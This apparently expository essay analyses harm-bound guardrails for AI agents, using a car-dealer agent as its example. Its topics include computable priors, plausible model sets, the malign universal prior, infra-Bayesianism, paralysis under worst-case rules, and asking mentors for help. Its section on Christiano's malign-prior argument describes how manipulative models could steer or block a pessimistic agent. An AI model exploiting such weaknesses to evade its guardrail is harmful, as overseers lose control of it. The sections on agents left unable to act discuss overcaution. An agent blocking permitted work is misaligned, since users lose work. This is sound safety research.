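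No computer can calculate the weights in this class either, because some of the programs never finish, as with the Golden Handcuffs agent's prior. A designer has to use a computable substitute, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that any such substitute rules out some sequence that a program can generate. For any computable predictor of sequences of 0s and 1s, there is a sequence in which each digit is the one the predictor rates less likely. The predictor gives each digit a probability of at most one half, so its probability for the first $n$ digits is at most $2^{-n}$, and its probability for the whole sequence is zero. But a short program can generate the sequence by running the predictor and always outputting the less likely digit.

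In practice, a fraudster with a copy of the agent's predictor could behave in whatever way the predictor rates least likely. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem uses a class of world models that run within fixed limits on time and memory, and assumes that the true environment does too. This assumption is hard to reconcile with a world that contains the agent's own computer, or someone else's copy of it, because that computer has to evaluate many such models at once.

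Approximate calculation can also remove a true model that was in the class to begin with. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) discusses theories whose predictions take a lot of computation. With limited computing power, a system will underestimate how well such a theory fits the data, and the theory will lose weight to ones that need less computation. The paper's example is quantum physics, which is replaced by the approximations of chemistry for large molecules and by biology for still larger systems. This is sensible if the aim is to predict well with limited computing power. It is a hazard for a harm bound, because the failure probability $\delta$ covers only unlucky data, not the loss of a true model that took too much computation to evaluate.

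### The choice of language

The length of a program depends on the programming language. A program in one language can run in another if an interpreter comes with it, so a model's weights in the two languages differ by a factor of at most about $2^k$, where $k$ is the length of the interpreter in bits. For a 100-bit interpreter, this bound is about $10^{30}$.

Defenders of universal priors reply that enough data will overcome any fixed factor. For predictions of the data, this is true of the ideal, uncomputable priors, but it is not guaranteed for computable substitutes. Each substitute gives zero weight to some computable worlds, and another substitute may give those worlds positive weight, so their predictions can differ forever.

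For predictions of harm, the reply can fail even in the ideal case. As long as the inspector's log is accurate, no data can change the ratio between the weights of the occurrence model (harm is deception) and the record model (harm is a logged deception), so any difference that comes from the language remains. The two might need programs of similar length in a language with a basic term for beliefs. But in a language based on database entries, the occurrence model might need 40 extra bits and so get about a trillionth of the record model's weight. Any ordinary value of α would then leave the occurrence model out of the set, so whoever chose the language would have decided whether undetected deception counts as harm.

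### Splitting a model into four

The plausible set can depend on the ontology even when there is no disagreement about program lengths. The arithmetic below follows directly from the definitions of the two kinds of plausible set and is not a published result.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.05$ and there are two models, a permissive one with a weight of 0.9 and a cautious one with a weight of 0.1. The cautious model is in the α set, because 0.1 is more than 0.05 times the running total of 1. A more careful designer then distinguishes four reasons why a buyer might be trusting (inexperience, haste, a friend's recommendation and a liking for the salesperson) and replaces the cautious model with four variants, each with a weight of 0.025. All four make the same predictions about the data and about harm as the model they replace. The first variant in the list needs a weight of at least $0.05 \times 0.925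 = 0.04625$, so it is left out, and so are the other three. A message that was forbidden is now allowed, although the total weight on the cautious predictions is still 0.1.

The theorem of Bengio and colleagues still holds after this split, and they explicitly allow duplicate theories when data depend on the agent. If the cautious view is correct, the true model is now one of the four variants and has a quarter of the prior weight, so the designer must divide α by four to keep the same guarantee. With $\delta = 0.05$, α has to be below 0.005 for the single model and below 0.00125 for the variants, and at that lower level all four are back in the set. But the designer can make this adjustment only if they know how finely the prior has divided the true model. The number of variants depends on the ontology, and a rich ontology of beliefs will offer many more ways to divide a model of a trusting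 buyer than an ontology of clicks and payments offers for its own models.

Cohen and Hutter's set handles splitting better. It always includes any model with a weight above $1-\beta$ and, by the same argument, at least one member of any group of models with a combined weight of at least $1-\beta$. With $\beta = 0.95$, the set includes the permissive model and three of the four variants, and one variant is enough to block the message.

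However, the representative may be the variant in its group that assigns the lowest probability of harm. If the four variants assign probabilities of 0.05, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and the first has the most weight, a set that includes only the first will allow the message at a threshold of 0.1. Before building either kind of set, a designer could merge variants that are the same in every relevant way. This is easy for exact duplicates, but when models differ slightly, somebody has to decide which differences matter.

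Adding permissive models can also remove a cautious one by diluting its weight. If a designer adds models that take 60 per cent of the total weight, the old permissive model's weight falls from 0.9 to 0.36 and the cautious one's from 0.1 to 0.04.

| Models and weights | α set, α = 0.05 | Cohen and Hutter's set, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive 0.9, cautious 0.1 | Cautious model in | Cautious model in |
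| Permissive 0.9, cautious 4 × 0.025 | All four out | Three of four in |
| Permissive 0.6 and 0.36, cautious 0.04 | Cautious model out | Cautious model out |
| Permissive 0.36 and 60 × 0.01, cautious 0.04 | Cautious model in | Cautious model in |

The last two rows have the same total weight on each side. The cautious model drops out if the additional weight is all in one model, but stays if 60 small models share it, because only models ranked above the cautious one count against it. The theorem still holds under dilution, for the same reason it holds under splitting. Dilution lowers the true model's prior weight to 40 per cent of what it was, so α has to fall in the same proportion. A designer who keeps the old α unknowingly loses part of the guarantee.

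### A veto for a model with a purpose

Each of these problems is a reason to choose a smaller α or a larger β. But either change adds more models that deserve little credence, and any one of them can block an action. If such a model is simply wrong, it makes the agent less useful. Some researchers also worry about models whose errors would serve somebody's purpose.

As nostalgebraist recounts in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?*, Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior may be "malign". This prior gives weight to every program, and some short programs describe universes with simple laws where intelligent beings evolve. These beings might work out that someone elsewhere is using the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then make a conspicuous part of their own universe match that person's observations exactly, until a false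 prediction would benefit them.

The honest explanation of a camera's footage also has a long program, because it has to describe our universe and then specify which of countless objects is the camera. The beings can concentrate on the observers whose decisions matter, so their program may be shorter. In a comment on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano called his original post "pretty unclear" and retold the argument as a story about how things might look to us if we came to believe we were living in the imagination of someone thinking about the universal prior.

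The damage a malign model could do depends on the decision rule. If an agent averages its models and the malign ones hold most of the weight, they determine its predictions. Under a worst-case rule over harm, they have influence at a much lower weight, but they can only block messages. As long as the true model is also in the set, any message the guardrail allows is acceptable under the true model, even if a malign model has blocked every other message. A malign model could cost the dealer sales or block a warning about faulty brakes, but it couldn't get a misleading message past the guardrail.

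The pessimistic agent is easier to steer, because it judges actions by their worst-case reward. Suppose a malign model predicts zero reward forever unless the agent sends one particular message. Every other action then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent sends the message if all its other plausible models predict some reward for it. Cohen and Hutter's precedent theorem limits this steering to the kinds of events that have happened before. If the message would be the first action to cause some event that the theorem covers, an altered copy of the true model predicts zero reward for the message too, and the agent defers to its mentor.

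Malign models also do damage simply by taking up prior weight. If they hold all but a millionth of the prior, the true model's weight is at most a millionth, so α has to be below $5 \times 10^{-8}$ to keep the chance of failure below 5 per cent.

Researchers still disagree about whether the threat is real. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) explains why he used to doubt it. He thought that if the best available reasoning says we may be in a simulation whose owners will interfere, we ought to believe that too, so a prior that takes the possibility seriously is not under attack. He has since partly changed his mind. One commenter on the post suggested that the problem belongs to decision theory, because simulators gain from invading a prior only if the agent would do what they want, and an agent that firmly refuses gives them no reason to try.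 Another asked where such an agent would get its model of the decision, since choosing to refuse already requires beliefs about who is simulating it and why. A worst-case rule is vulnerable here because it always gives in to a sufficiently alarming prediction, which would make an invasion worthwhile.

The argument also needs beings who can understand a predictor well enough to manipulate it while using much less computation than the predictor itself. Whether this is plausible is disputed. A reply to nostalgebraist accepts that a malign model has to run a more efficient algorithm than the system that contains it, but argues that such gaps are very common because there is nearly always a range of algorithms for the same problem. A strict limit on each model's running time would exclude programs that simulate whole universes step by step, but not programs that reach the same conclusions by a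 shortcut. David Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the universal prior isn't essential to the argument. If he is right, replacing that prior with a narrower class is not a complete answer.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues answer Christiano's argument. A theory with a hidden agenda needs extra bits to describe the agenda, and ten extra bits divide its prior by 1,024. The agenda also uses computation that the theory needs for accurate predictions. They add that the threat needs more research.

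Their answer assumes that a dishonest theory is an honest one plus a hidden agenda, but Christiano argues that the honest theory may be the longer one. The answer also works better when averaging over theories than when taking the worst case. Suppose the honest theory has a weight of 0.5 and α is 0.00005, as in the earlier example with a prior of one in a thousand. Ten extra bits leave the dishonest version with a weight of about 0.0005, ten times the weight required to stay in the set. The agenda has to add at least 14 bits before α excludes it. Bengio and colleagues plausibly expect an elaborate agenda to add many more than ten bits, but for the universal class α was $5 \times 10^{-303}$, so the agenda would have to add about a thousand bits to be excluded.

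### Theories that leave things open

The true-model assumption requires one model that is right about everything. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem whether bounds could instead use partial theories, like people's cautious accounts of what might go wrong. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, is the most developed attempt to reason with partial hypotheses.

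In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is roughly a set of probability distributions, so it can leave some things open. It might state that between 5 and 15 per cent of buyers misread a certain message without specifying when they reply, how they pay or what else they believe. The agent values a plan under a hypothesis by the lowest expected utility in the set, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule. If the truth lies inside one of the sets, the agent can hope to do at least as well as that set's worst case, even if the truth is not itself one of the hypotheses.

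The same method would work for a prohibition. The guardrail would take the highest probability of harm within each hypothesis, 0.15 in this case, and block the message if the threshold is 0.1. But infra-Bayesianism takes the worst case only within each hypothesis, then averages across hypotheses by weight. Suppose one hypothesis has a weight of 0.9 and allows a harm probability of up to 0.02, while another has a weight of 0.1 and allows up to 0.6. The weighted average of the two upper limits is $0.018 + 0.06 = 0.078$, which is below the threshold, so the guardrail allows the message. A designer who wants any single plausible hypothesis to be enough to block a message must also take the maximum across hypotheses, which raises the questions about cut-offs, splitting and dilution.

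Learning is harder with sets too, because Bayes' rule needs each hypothesis to give the data a single probability. Suppose three of the first ten buyers complain. A hypothesis that fixes the complaint rate at 0.25 gives that exact sequence a probability of 0.0021. A hypothesis that allows any rate contains a distribution that gives it 0.0022, and for any other sequence its best member would also do at least as well as the fixed rate. If hypotheses were scored by their best member, the vaguest would therefore never lose weight, and since it rules out nothing, it would block everything. Scoring them by their worst member would let a single observation refute the vague hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel's update rule avoids both problems by also tracking the utility at stake in histories that didn't occur. It tracks this utility so that an agent that plans for the worst case doesn't abandon its plan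 halfway through.

The worst case can include anything a partial theory leaves open. In the example of the buyer with the translation app, if no hypothesis fixes how messages reach the buyer, the sets contain the truth, but they also contain an app that reverses the meaning of every sentence, so no message is safe. For any message to be allowed, a hypothesis has to include some assumption about the app, and if that assumption is false, the truth is outside the set again. Partial theories still reduce the problem considerably, because a designer needs to be right only about the matters that affect harm.

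### World models that someone can check

Another approach makes the world model something people can inspect. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose building AI systems from a world model, a safety specification that states which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks proposed actions or policies against both. Bengio and colleagues present their own harm bounds as one way to build the verifier in this framework. They describe it as an open question whether and how anyone can carry out the whole programme.

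The framework allows several kinds of world model, which offer increasingly strong assurance. The weakest is a trained simulator that nobody can interpret. Next come probabilistic causal models that a machine may have helped write but human experts have audited, and then models proven to be *sound abstractions* of physical law. A sound abstraction allows everything that the underlying physics allows, and perhaps more, so a harm that it rules out can't happen. The strongest guarantees hold in every possible world and so need no world model.

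An audit helps because experts can object to a particular assumption, such as that buyers read every sentence of a message, without supplying a complete theory of buyers. But auditors can miss what everyone else has missed. A sound abstraction doesn't have that weakness, and engineers may be able to build one for a lift or a chemical plant. The dealership would require one that is derived from the physics of brains and phones and provably covers everything a buyer might come to believe, and nobody has anything close to that.

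*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that designers would already need the assurance about the world that the guarantee was supposed to provide in order to verify that a class of models contains one adequate for predicting harm across open-ended domains. On this view, the problem is more fundamental than a shortage of good models. The note calls the verification and the assurance "co-circular", but presents this as a description of the work remaining, not a refutation.

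This objection is serious for open-ended domains, and the experts' audit doesn't escape it, but it is too strong as a general claim. Knowing that a set contains an adequate model requires much less than knowing which model it is. A chemical engineer who can't say which of five reactions is occurring in a tank may have excellent grounds for believing that it is one of the five, and the worst case over those five is then useful. The reasoning is circular only where nobody can list the possibilities with any confidence, as with the beliefs of an unknown buyer.

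A designer could use guarantees that need no world model, but these restrict what a prohibition can be about. For example, a program can check that no message omits a collision recorded in the dealer's files, and that guarantee holds whatever buyers are like. No program can guarantee "Never deceive a buyer" in this way, because for any message there is a possible world in which it deceives someone.

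## When does the requirement leave an agent unable to act?

The worst-case rule can leave an agent with no permitted action for several reasons, and a fix for one often doesn't help with the others. For example, if every message deceives someone in some possible world, a set of plausible world models broad enough to be safe may block every message.

### How an agent runs out of permitted actions

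An agent can be left with no permitted action even if each plausible model permits something, because every action may be prohibited under at least one model. Suppose the car dealer's agent has a threshold of 0.1 and two models of the buyer. The trusting buyer takes a passed inspection to mean that the car has never been in a collision. The nervous buyer takes any mention of a collision to mean that the car is still unsafe, which is false because the garage repaired it properly. The entries below are the probabilities that the buyer ends up with a false belief.

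| Action | Trusting buyer | Nervous buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Mention the collision and the repair | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Mention only the inspection | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Say nothing | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The trusting-buyer model permits full disclosure and the nervous-buyer model permits the shorter message, but the rule blocks all three actions. A single extreme model could also block all three, such as one where the buyer is so distrustful of dealers that anything the agent does leads the buyer to some false belief.

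Doing nothing can also be harmful, although designers often treat it as the safe fallback. A buyer who hears nothing about a collision may assume there wasn't one, and if, in a plausible model, the brakes are about to fail, silence could kill someone. A designer could make silence permissible by defining harm so that only the agent's messages can cause it, but the agent would then be free to withhold the warning about the brakes.

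If the threshold is zero, the agent can't act even when its models are accurate and inaction is harmless, because saying "Good morning" might mislead a buyer one time in a billion. More evidence can refute the nervous-buyer model, but it won't eliminate that small risk.

Evidence can only help an agent that can collect it. In Bengio and colleagues' bandit experiment, a guardrail with a very small $\alpha$ often blocked every arm before the first step, so the agent could not collect any.

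### Two skiers

Moral absolutism, the view that some acts are wrong however much good they would do, has a similar problem. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, ask what an absolutist should do when it is unclear whether an act is of the forbidden kind. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Shooting him would kill an innocent person if he has no idea that anyone is below, but not if he is setting off the avalanche on purpose, and nobody can be sure which is true.

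An absolutist who forbids any risk of killing an innocent person forbids almost everything, including driving. Forbidding only acts that are certain to kill an innocent person would rule out almost nothing, because hardly anything is certain. The obvious compromise is a probability threshold, which would permit shooting someone who is sufficiently unlikely to be innocent.

Jackson and Smith object that a threshold can permit two acts separately but forbid them together. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the skier has a 0.06 chance of being innocent, so the rescuer may shoot. A second skier, with the same chance of being innocent, is about to bury another ten people, so the rescuer may shoot him too. But if the two chances are independent, the probability that shooting both kills at least one innocent person is $1 - 0.94^2$, or about 0.12, which is over the limit. Shooting both skiers is just shooting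 each of them, so the threshold seems to contradict itself. Philosophers call the principle at stake *agglomeration*: if you ought to do one thing and ought to do another, you ought to do both.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that constraints are grounded in the status of individual people. Each skier has a right not to be killed if he is likely enough to be innocent, and that right depends only on the evidence about him. The 0.12 chance of innocence applies to the two skiers as a pair, and no individual has a right based on it. On this view the rescuer may shoot both.

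For an artificial agent, the reply amounts to a change in the harm variable. Instead of one variable for "somebody is deceived", there is a variable $H_i$ for each person $i$, and the rule becomes

$$\max_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t} P_\nu(H_i = 1 \mid h_t, a) \le \theta \quad \text{for every person } i$$

This answers the charge of inconsistency only when each action endangers a different person. If the agent repeatedly puts the same buyer at risk, that buyer's risk accumulates, and the individual constraint must account for the total. A catastrophe that could kill everyone is the extreme case, since every risky action threatens the same people.

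### Ten per cent, twenty-five times

A guardrail that limits each action to a 10 per cent chance of harm has the same problem as the rescuer's threshold. If an agent takes several actions with independent risks, each at that limit, the chance of at least one harm is about 52 per cent after seven actions, 93 per cent after 25 and 99 per cent after 44.

If the 25 buyers are all different people, Aboodi and colleagues could accept this result, because no buyer faces a risk above 10 per cent, but a dealer who has ordered the agent never to deceive anyone presumably would not accept it.

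Adding risks together can also exaggerate them. Suppose all 25 messages repeat the result of one inspection, which has a 10 per cent chance of being a forgery. Either every message is false or none is, so the probability of at least one deception stays at 10 per cent however many are sent. An agent has to evaluate the whole course of action under each world model, because the models record which risks depend on the same fact.

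### The case for staying at home

A threshold does not help if harm is nearly certain whatever the agent does. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, claim that ordinary moral constraints have this problem once they cover long-run effects. Most people who reject consequentialism think that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to provide benefits. According to a passage quoted in *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), nobody has more reason to expect benefits than harms among the indirect effects of an action. Since nearly everything people do has many indirect effects, and the harms count for more, they should do as little as possible.

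*Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020) gives the example of driving to the cinema. The drive slightly changes the traffic, which changes when other people get home and so which children they conceive. Those children and their descendants will cause some car accidents that would not have happened otherwise, and prevent others. If the drive eventually leads to 100 deaths and prevents 100 different ones, a consequentialist can cancel them out. Someone who gives harms one and a half times the weight of benefits has to count the deaths caused as 150 against the 100 prevented, and so should stay at home.

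MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred response is to accept, in practice, a very demanding duty to do good, with a focus on the long term, rather than to stay at home. Defenders of constraints can instead reject the idea of causation behind the argument. People might blame an arms dealer for a murder, but they wouldn't blame every company whose supplies made the murder possible. Similarly, a driver who changes which children are born is in some sense a cause of later accidents, but has not done harm in the sense that matters to a constraint.

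This second reply seems right about drivers, and it matters for how designers define harm. If $H = 1$ whenever somebody dies who would otherwise have lived, an accurate model assigns every message a harm probability close to 1, and any lower threshold forbids them all. So the definition has to restrict which kinds of causal chain count. But a definition that ignores long, indirect chains also misses harmful plans that work through them.

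### Spending a budget of risk

Raising the threshold above zero solves only the problem of requiring zero risk. The agent is still unable to act in the case in the table above, where each action has a harm probability of at least 0.3 under one of the models. The higher threshold also lets small risks accumulate.

A *risk budget* deals with accumulation by limiting the probability of harm over a whole course of action. If the budget for a day is 0.1 and each message has an independent risk of 0.01, the agent can send ten messages, for a total risk of about 0.096. An eleventh would raise the total to about 0.105. The budget also avoids Jackson and Smith's inconsistency, because it applies to the two shootings as a single course of action.

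But whether the agent may send a message then depends on what it has already done. It answers a question for the first ten buyers of the day but not for the eleventh, even though neither the question nor the buyer is relevantly different. Someone must also decide what counts as one course of action. If the dealer runs ten agents and gives each a separate budget of 0.1, the chance that at least one of them causes harm could be as high as 65 per cent.

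A risk budget for an agent's whole lifetime is even harder to meet. An agent with no fixed end date can keep its total risk below 0.1 by limiting the risk of message $t$ to $0.1/(t(t+1))$, since these limits add up to 0.1. By the thousandth message, the limit is about one in ten million. Unless the agent's estimates of harm fall as quickly as the limits, it will gradually stop acting. It therefore has to learn which actions are safe before the limits become too strict.

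### A default that is always allowed

Another remedy is to judge each action against a default action $a_0$, such as silence, and to block it only if it makes harm more likely:

$$\max_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t} \big[ P_\nu(H=1 \mid h_t, a) - P_\nu(H=1 \mid h_t, a_0) \big] \le \theta$$

The default always passes this test because its difference from itself is zero, so the agent always has at least one permitted action. A model that gives every action the same high probability of harm also no longer rules out any action, because all its differences are zero. The Scientist AI's guardrail uses this kind of comparison, with withholding an answer as the default.

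With the trusting and nervous buyers, however, this rule permits only silence. Full disclosure raises the probability of harm by 0.15 for the nervous buyer compared with silence, and the shorter message raises it by 0.20 for the trusting one. The agent therefore says nothing, even though under one of its models, silence has a 40 per cent chance of leaving the buyer with a false belief. The agent isn't strictly paralysed, because silence is a permitted option, but silence doesn't help the buyer.

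The rule also has to compare the probability of harm, not the identity of the victims. Driving to the cinema and staying at home lead to about the same number of deaths, but different people die. If the rule counted as a victim everyone who dies after the drive but would have lived under the default, it would forbid the drive for the reason given in the paralysis argument.

Researchers who study learning under constraints also often give their agents a safe default. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that to ensure the agent never breaks its constraint, these researchers generally make two further assumptions. They assume that the damage from any one step is limited and that the default satisfies the constraint by a known margin. The agent can then use that margin to experiment.

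Suppose the limit on the probability of harm is 0.1 and the default causes harm with probability 0.04. The agent can try an untested action with probability 0.0625, even if that action is certain to cause harm, because $0.9375 \times 0.04 + 0.0625 \times 1 = 0.1$. If the default caused harm with probability 0.099, the agent could experiment only about once in 900 steps. Experimenting this way is reasonable when the harm is an occasional misleading message, but not when its severity has no limit, because then no positive probability of trying a disastrous action is small enough.

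### Saying "I don't know"

When plausible models disagree, the agent can ask someone who knows. Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh studied this idea in 2008 under the name *knows what it knows* (KWIK) learning. A KWIK learner must never give a wrong answer, but it can say "I don't know" and then learn the correct answer.

Given a finite list of deterministic hypotheses, the learner keeps every hypothesis that fits all the answers so far. If they all make the same prediction, it gives that prediction. If any two disagree, it abstains by outputting "I don't know", receives the right answer and discards every hypothesis that predicted something else. Each abstention removes at least one hypothesis, and the correct one always remains, so $n$ hypotheses allow at most $n-1$ abstentions.

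If the dealer's agent starts with eight readings of "never deceive a buyer", each of which clearly permits or forbids any given message, it will consult the dealer at most seven times in total. If the readings split evenly over each disputed message, three questions are enough. In the worst case, each answer rules out only one reading, and the agent needs all seven questions.

With 1,024 hypotheses, a KWIK learner might have to ask 1,023 times to avoid ever making a mistake. A learner that went with the majority of the surviving hypotheses would make at most ten mistakes, since each one eliminates at least half of the hypotheses. The KWIK learner also relies on the true-model assumption, because if the correct hypothesis is missing, all the others can agree on a wrong answer. The bound of 1,023 questions applies only to deterministic hypotheses. If a buyer's complaint has probability 0.5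 under one model and 0.6 under another, no single observation refutes either, so the agent must ask many times to tell them apart.

Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, applied a similar rule to translating questions into formal queries. Their system answered only when every model consistent with its training data gave the same translation. They proved that its answers are always correct if the family of models contains the right one, even if an adversary chooses the questions. They demonstrated the method on GeoQuery, a standard set of questions about US geography. Such a rule lowers *coverage*, the share of questions the system answers.

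Their system needed to check only two of the infinitely many consistent models. The reason is easiest to see in a simplified case where a phrase's meaning is the sum of the meanings of its parts. The meaning of "price of the Fiat" is then the meaning of "price of the Ford" minus that of "mileage of the Ford" plus that of "mileage of the Fiat", so every model that fits those three examples must agree on it. The examples don't determine the meaning of "colour of the Fiat", so two consistent models picked at random will almost certainly disagree about it, and the system should decline to answer.

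This shortcut is attractive because a harm bound requires searching for the most cautious model, which is very difficult. But the shortcut depends on the models' simple structure, and nobody has shown that a similar one works for world models with different ontologies. Unanimity is also stricter than a prohibition requires, because a guardrail's models can make different predictions about a message as long as they all assign it a probability of harm below the threshold.

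### When a few questions are not enough

If mistakes can be permanent, an agent needs prior knowledge or somebody to ask. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent faces two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which, so no method of choosing can guarantee a good result.

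Plaut and colleagues study how often an agent must ask a mentor for help. In their model, the agent sees a situation at each of $T$ steps, then either chooses an action or lets the mentor choose. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of avoiding it at every step is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from what the mentor does. The aim is to match the mentor's product, so small risks count against the agent even when they are spread over many steps.

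Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent can't safely ask for help less and less often. They represent the possible situations as points between 0 and 1 and divide that range into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent identify it in the others. An agent that rarely asks therefore has to guess in most sections.

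Suppose an agent takes a million steps across 10,000 sections and can ask 1,000 questions. The chance that a wrong action causes catastrophe rises from zero at the edge of a section to one in 20,000 at its centre. The agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections, so it guesses at about 900,000 steps and gets half of them wrong. Each wrong guess has an average chance of one in 40,000 of causing catastrophe, so over 450,000 wrong guesses the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about $e^{-11.25}$, or one in 77,000.

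### What makes asking less often safe

The agent can do much better under two conditions. The first, *local generalisation*, requires that advice for one situation be nearly as good in a similar one:

$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

Here $\mu_t(x, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in situation $x$ at step $t$, $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, and $x'$ is another situation. If the two situations are close, copying the mentor's action from one to the other adds little risk. $L$ limits how quickly this added risk grows with the distance between them.

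The other condition is that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of situations for which the class includes a policy for every possible pattern of yes-or-no choices. This number grows with $T$ in the impossibility proof. If it is instead fixed at $d$, learning is possible provided that no group of situations comes up more than $1/\sigma$ times as often as it would under some fixed baseline distribution. If an adversary can choose the situations freely, the class must have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner.

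The algorithm combines an ordinary learner, which limits how many mistakes the agent makes, with a test for unfamiliar situations, which limits how dangerous each mistake can be. The learner gives each policy in the class a weight, and lowers the weights of those that fail to predict the mentor's choices. At each step it proposes an action. The agent takes that action if the mentor has taken it in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. It also asks at random now and then, to keep the learner up to date.

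*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, which appeared in a journal in 2026, generalises this result. Its measure of regret adds up how much less likely the agent's actions are than the mentor's to avoid catastrophe over the whole run. For situations described by $n$ numerical features, the bounds are

$$\text{regret} \in O\!\left(L\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}}\Big(d\log T + \tfrac{1}{\sigma}\Big)\right), \qquad \text{questions} \in O\!\left(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\Big(d + \tfrac{1}{\sigma} + \mathbb{E}[D^n]\Big)\right)$$

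where $D$ is the greatest distance between any two situations the agent meets. As $T$ grows, the extra risk over the entire run tends to zero, and so does the share of steps at which the agent asks. This doesn't mean that an agent already at work becomes steadily safer. It means that an agent built for a longer run can use a stricter test of familiarity, and so take less risk in total.

These bounds require fewer questions than those in the paper that introduced the model, but give a weaker guarantee about risk. With one feature, and ignoring logarithms, the number of questions grows with $T^{3/4}$ instead of $T^{5/6}$, while the bound on regret shrinks with $T^{-1/4}$ instead of $T^{-1/3}$.

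The number of features matters far more. Setting all the constants in the bound on the number of questions to 1 gives a rough idea of how often the agent has to ask.

| Features, $n$ | Share of a million steps at which the agent asks | Steps before that share falls to 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 per cent | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 10 per cent | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 53 per cent | $10^{44}$ |
| 100 | 93 per cent | $10^{404}$ |

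According to the paper, the bounds are barely better than asking the mentor all the time when $n$ is large, because the mentor's answers have to cover an $n$-dimensional space, though starting with a set of recorded examples could help considerably.

An agent can avoid catastrophe and still be useless, so the same paper also proves a bound on lost reward. If an algorithm's regret about catastrophe is at most $R$ in every environment that satisfies the conditions, its expected total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most $(T+1)R$. Since $R$ tends to zero, the average shortfall per step does too. The agent and the mentor start from the same position, and after that each one's situation depends on its own earlier actions. If the agent drives away half the dealer's customers, the lost sales add to its shortfall, which they would not in Cohen and Hutter's comparison.

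### Whom to ask, and about what

These results replace a prior over world models with a measure of distance between situations, but that measure still depends on the choice of ontology. "The car has a full service history" and "The car has a service history" are almost identical as strings of letters, but one may be true and the other false. In the paper's example, if the risk of cancer jumps for any spot on an X-ray larger than 3 mm, a 3.1 mm spot is not really similar to a 3 mm one, and a good description of the situation has to reflect that.

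The agent doesn't need a full description of a situation and only has to measure how far it is from earlier ones, but the proofs assume that it measures this perfectly. The paper compares this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build. The paper also assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant about its situation, but the dealer's agent can't observe what a buyer believes.

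Some experimental evidence concerns *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent learns a goal that fits its training but leads it to act wrongly in other situations. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), a paper from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, Tu Trinh and colleagues asked whether an agent can avoid this by asking for help when it is uncertain. They answered "mostly yes", but found substantial weaknesses in current methods.

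All of these guarantees depend on the mentor, as do those of Ebtekar and Cohen. Plaut and colleagues measure the agent against its mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor can satisfy the bounds and still cause a catastrophe. They say that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one, it may be better to avoid the application. The mentor may also face the same dilemma as the agent. If the dealer doesn't know whether the buyer is trusting or nervous, handing over the conversation transfers the risk without removing it. Asking the buyer what they have understood would then be better.

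### Nobody to ask

As more AI systems come into use, giving each one a human supervisor may become impractical. Liaw and Plaut therefore ask what an agent can learn if its only alternative to acting is to abstain. Their agent already has a policy that works well in familiar situations. At each step it either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows the policy, for a reward that is at most 1 but has no lower limit. When it abstains, it doesn't find out what would have happened if it had acted.

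The algorithm trusts situations within a certain distance of familiar ones and always abstains outside that region. The region grows with the logarithm of the planned number of steps, so that the harm from one bad result inside it is tolerable over the whole run. The algorithm divides the region into small cells and follows the policy in each cell until the results show with high confidence that doing so is harmful. It then abstains in that cell permanently.

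Inside the trusted region, this reverses the worst-case rule, under which a harmful possibility blocks an action until the evidence rules it out. The agent can learn because it risks tolerable mistakes. When situations are drawn independently from any fixed distribution, its average shortfall per step, compared with always making the better choice, tends to zero. But the designer has to specify in advance how quickly rewards can change from one situation to the next, and Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that the designer may not know this.

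Liaw and Plaut also prove that an agent can't always overcome its caution. Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps, and every situation it meets is at a distance of 1,000 from anything familiar. Following the policy might earn 1 point every time, or it might earn −999 if rewards fall by one point for each unit of distance. The agent can find out only by trying. It could lose 999 points in a single attempt, but if it never tries, it could miss out on 1,000 points. Whatever it does, its expected shortfall in one of the two cases is proportional to the number of steps. Liaw and Plaut conclude that such an agent has no safe way to explore and must abstain at every step.

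## How much performance does the caution cost?

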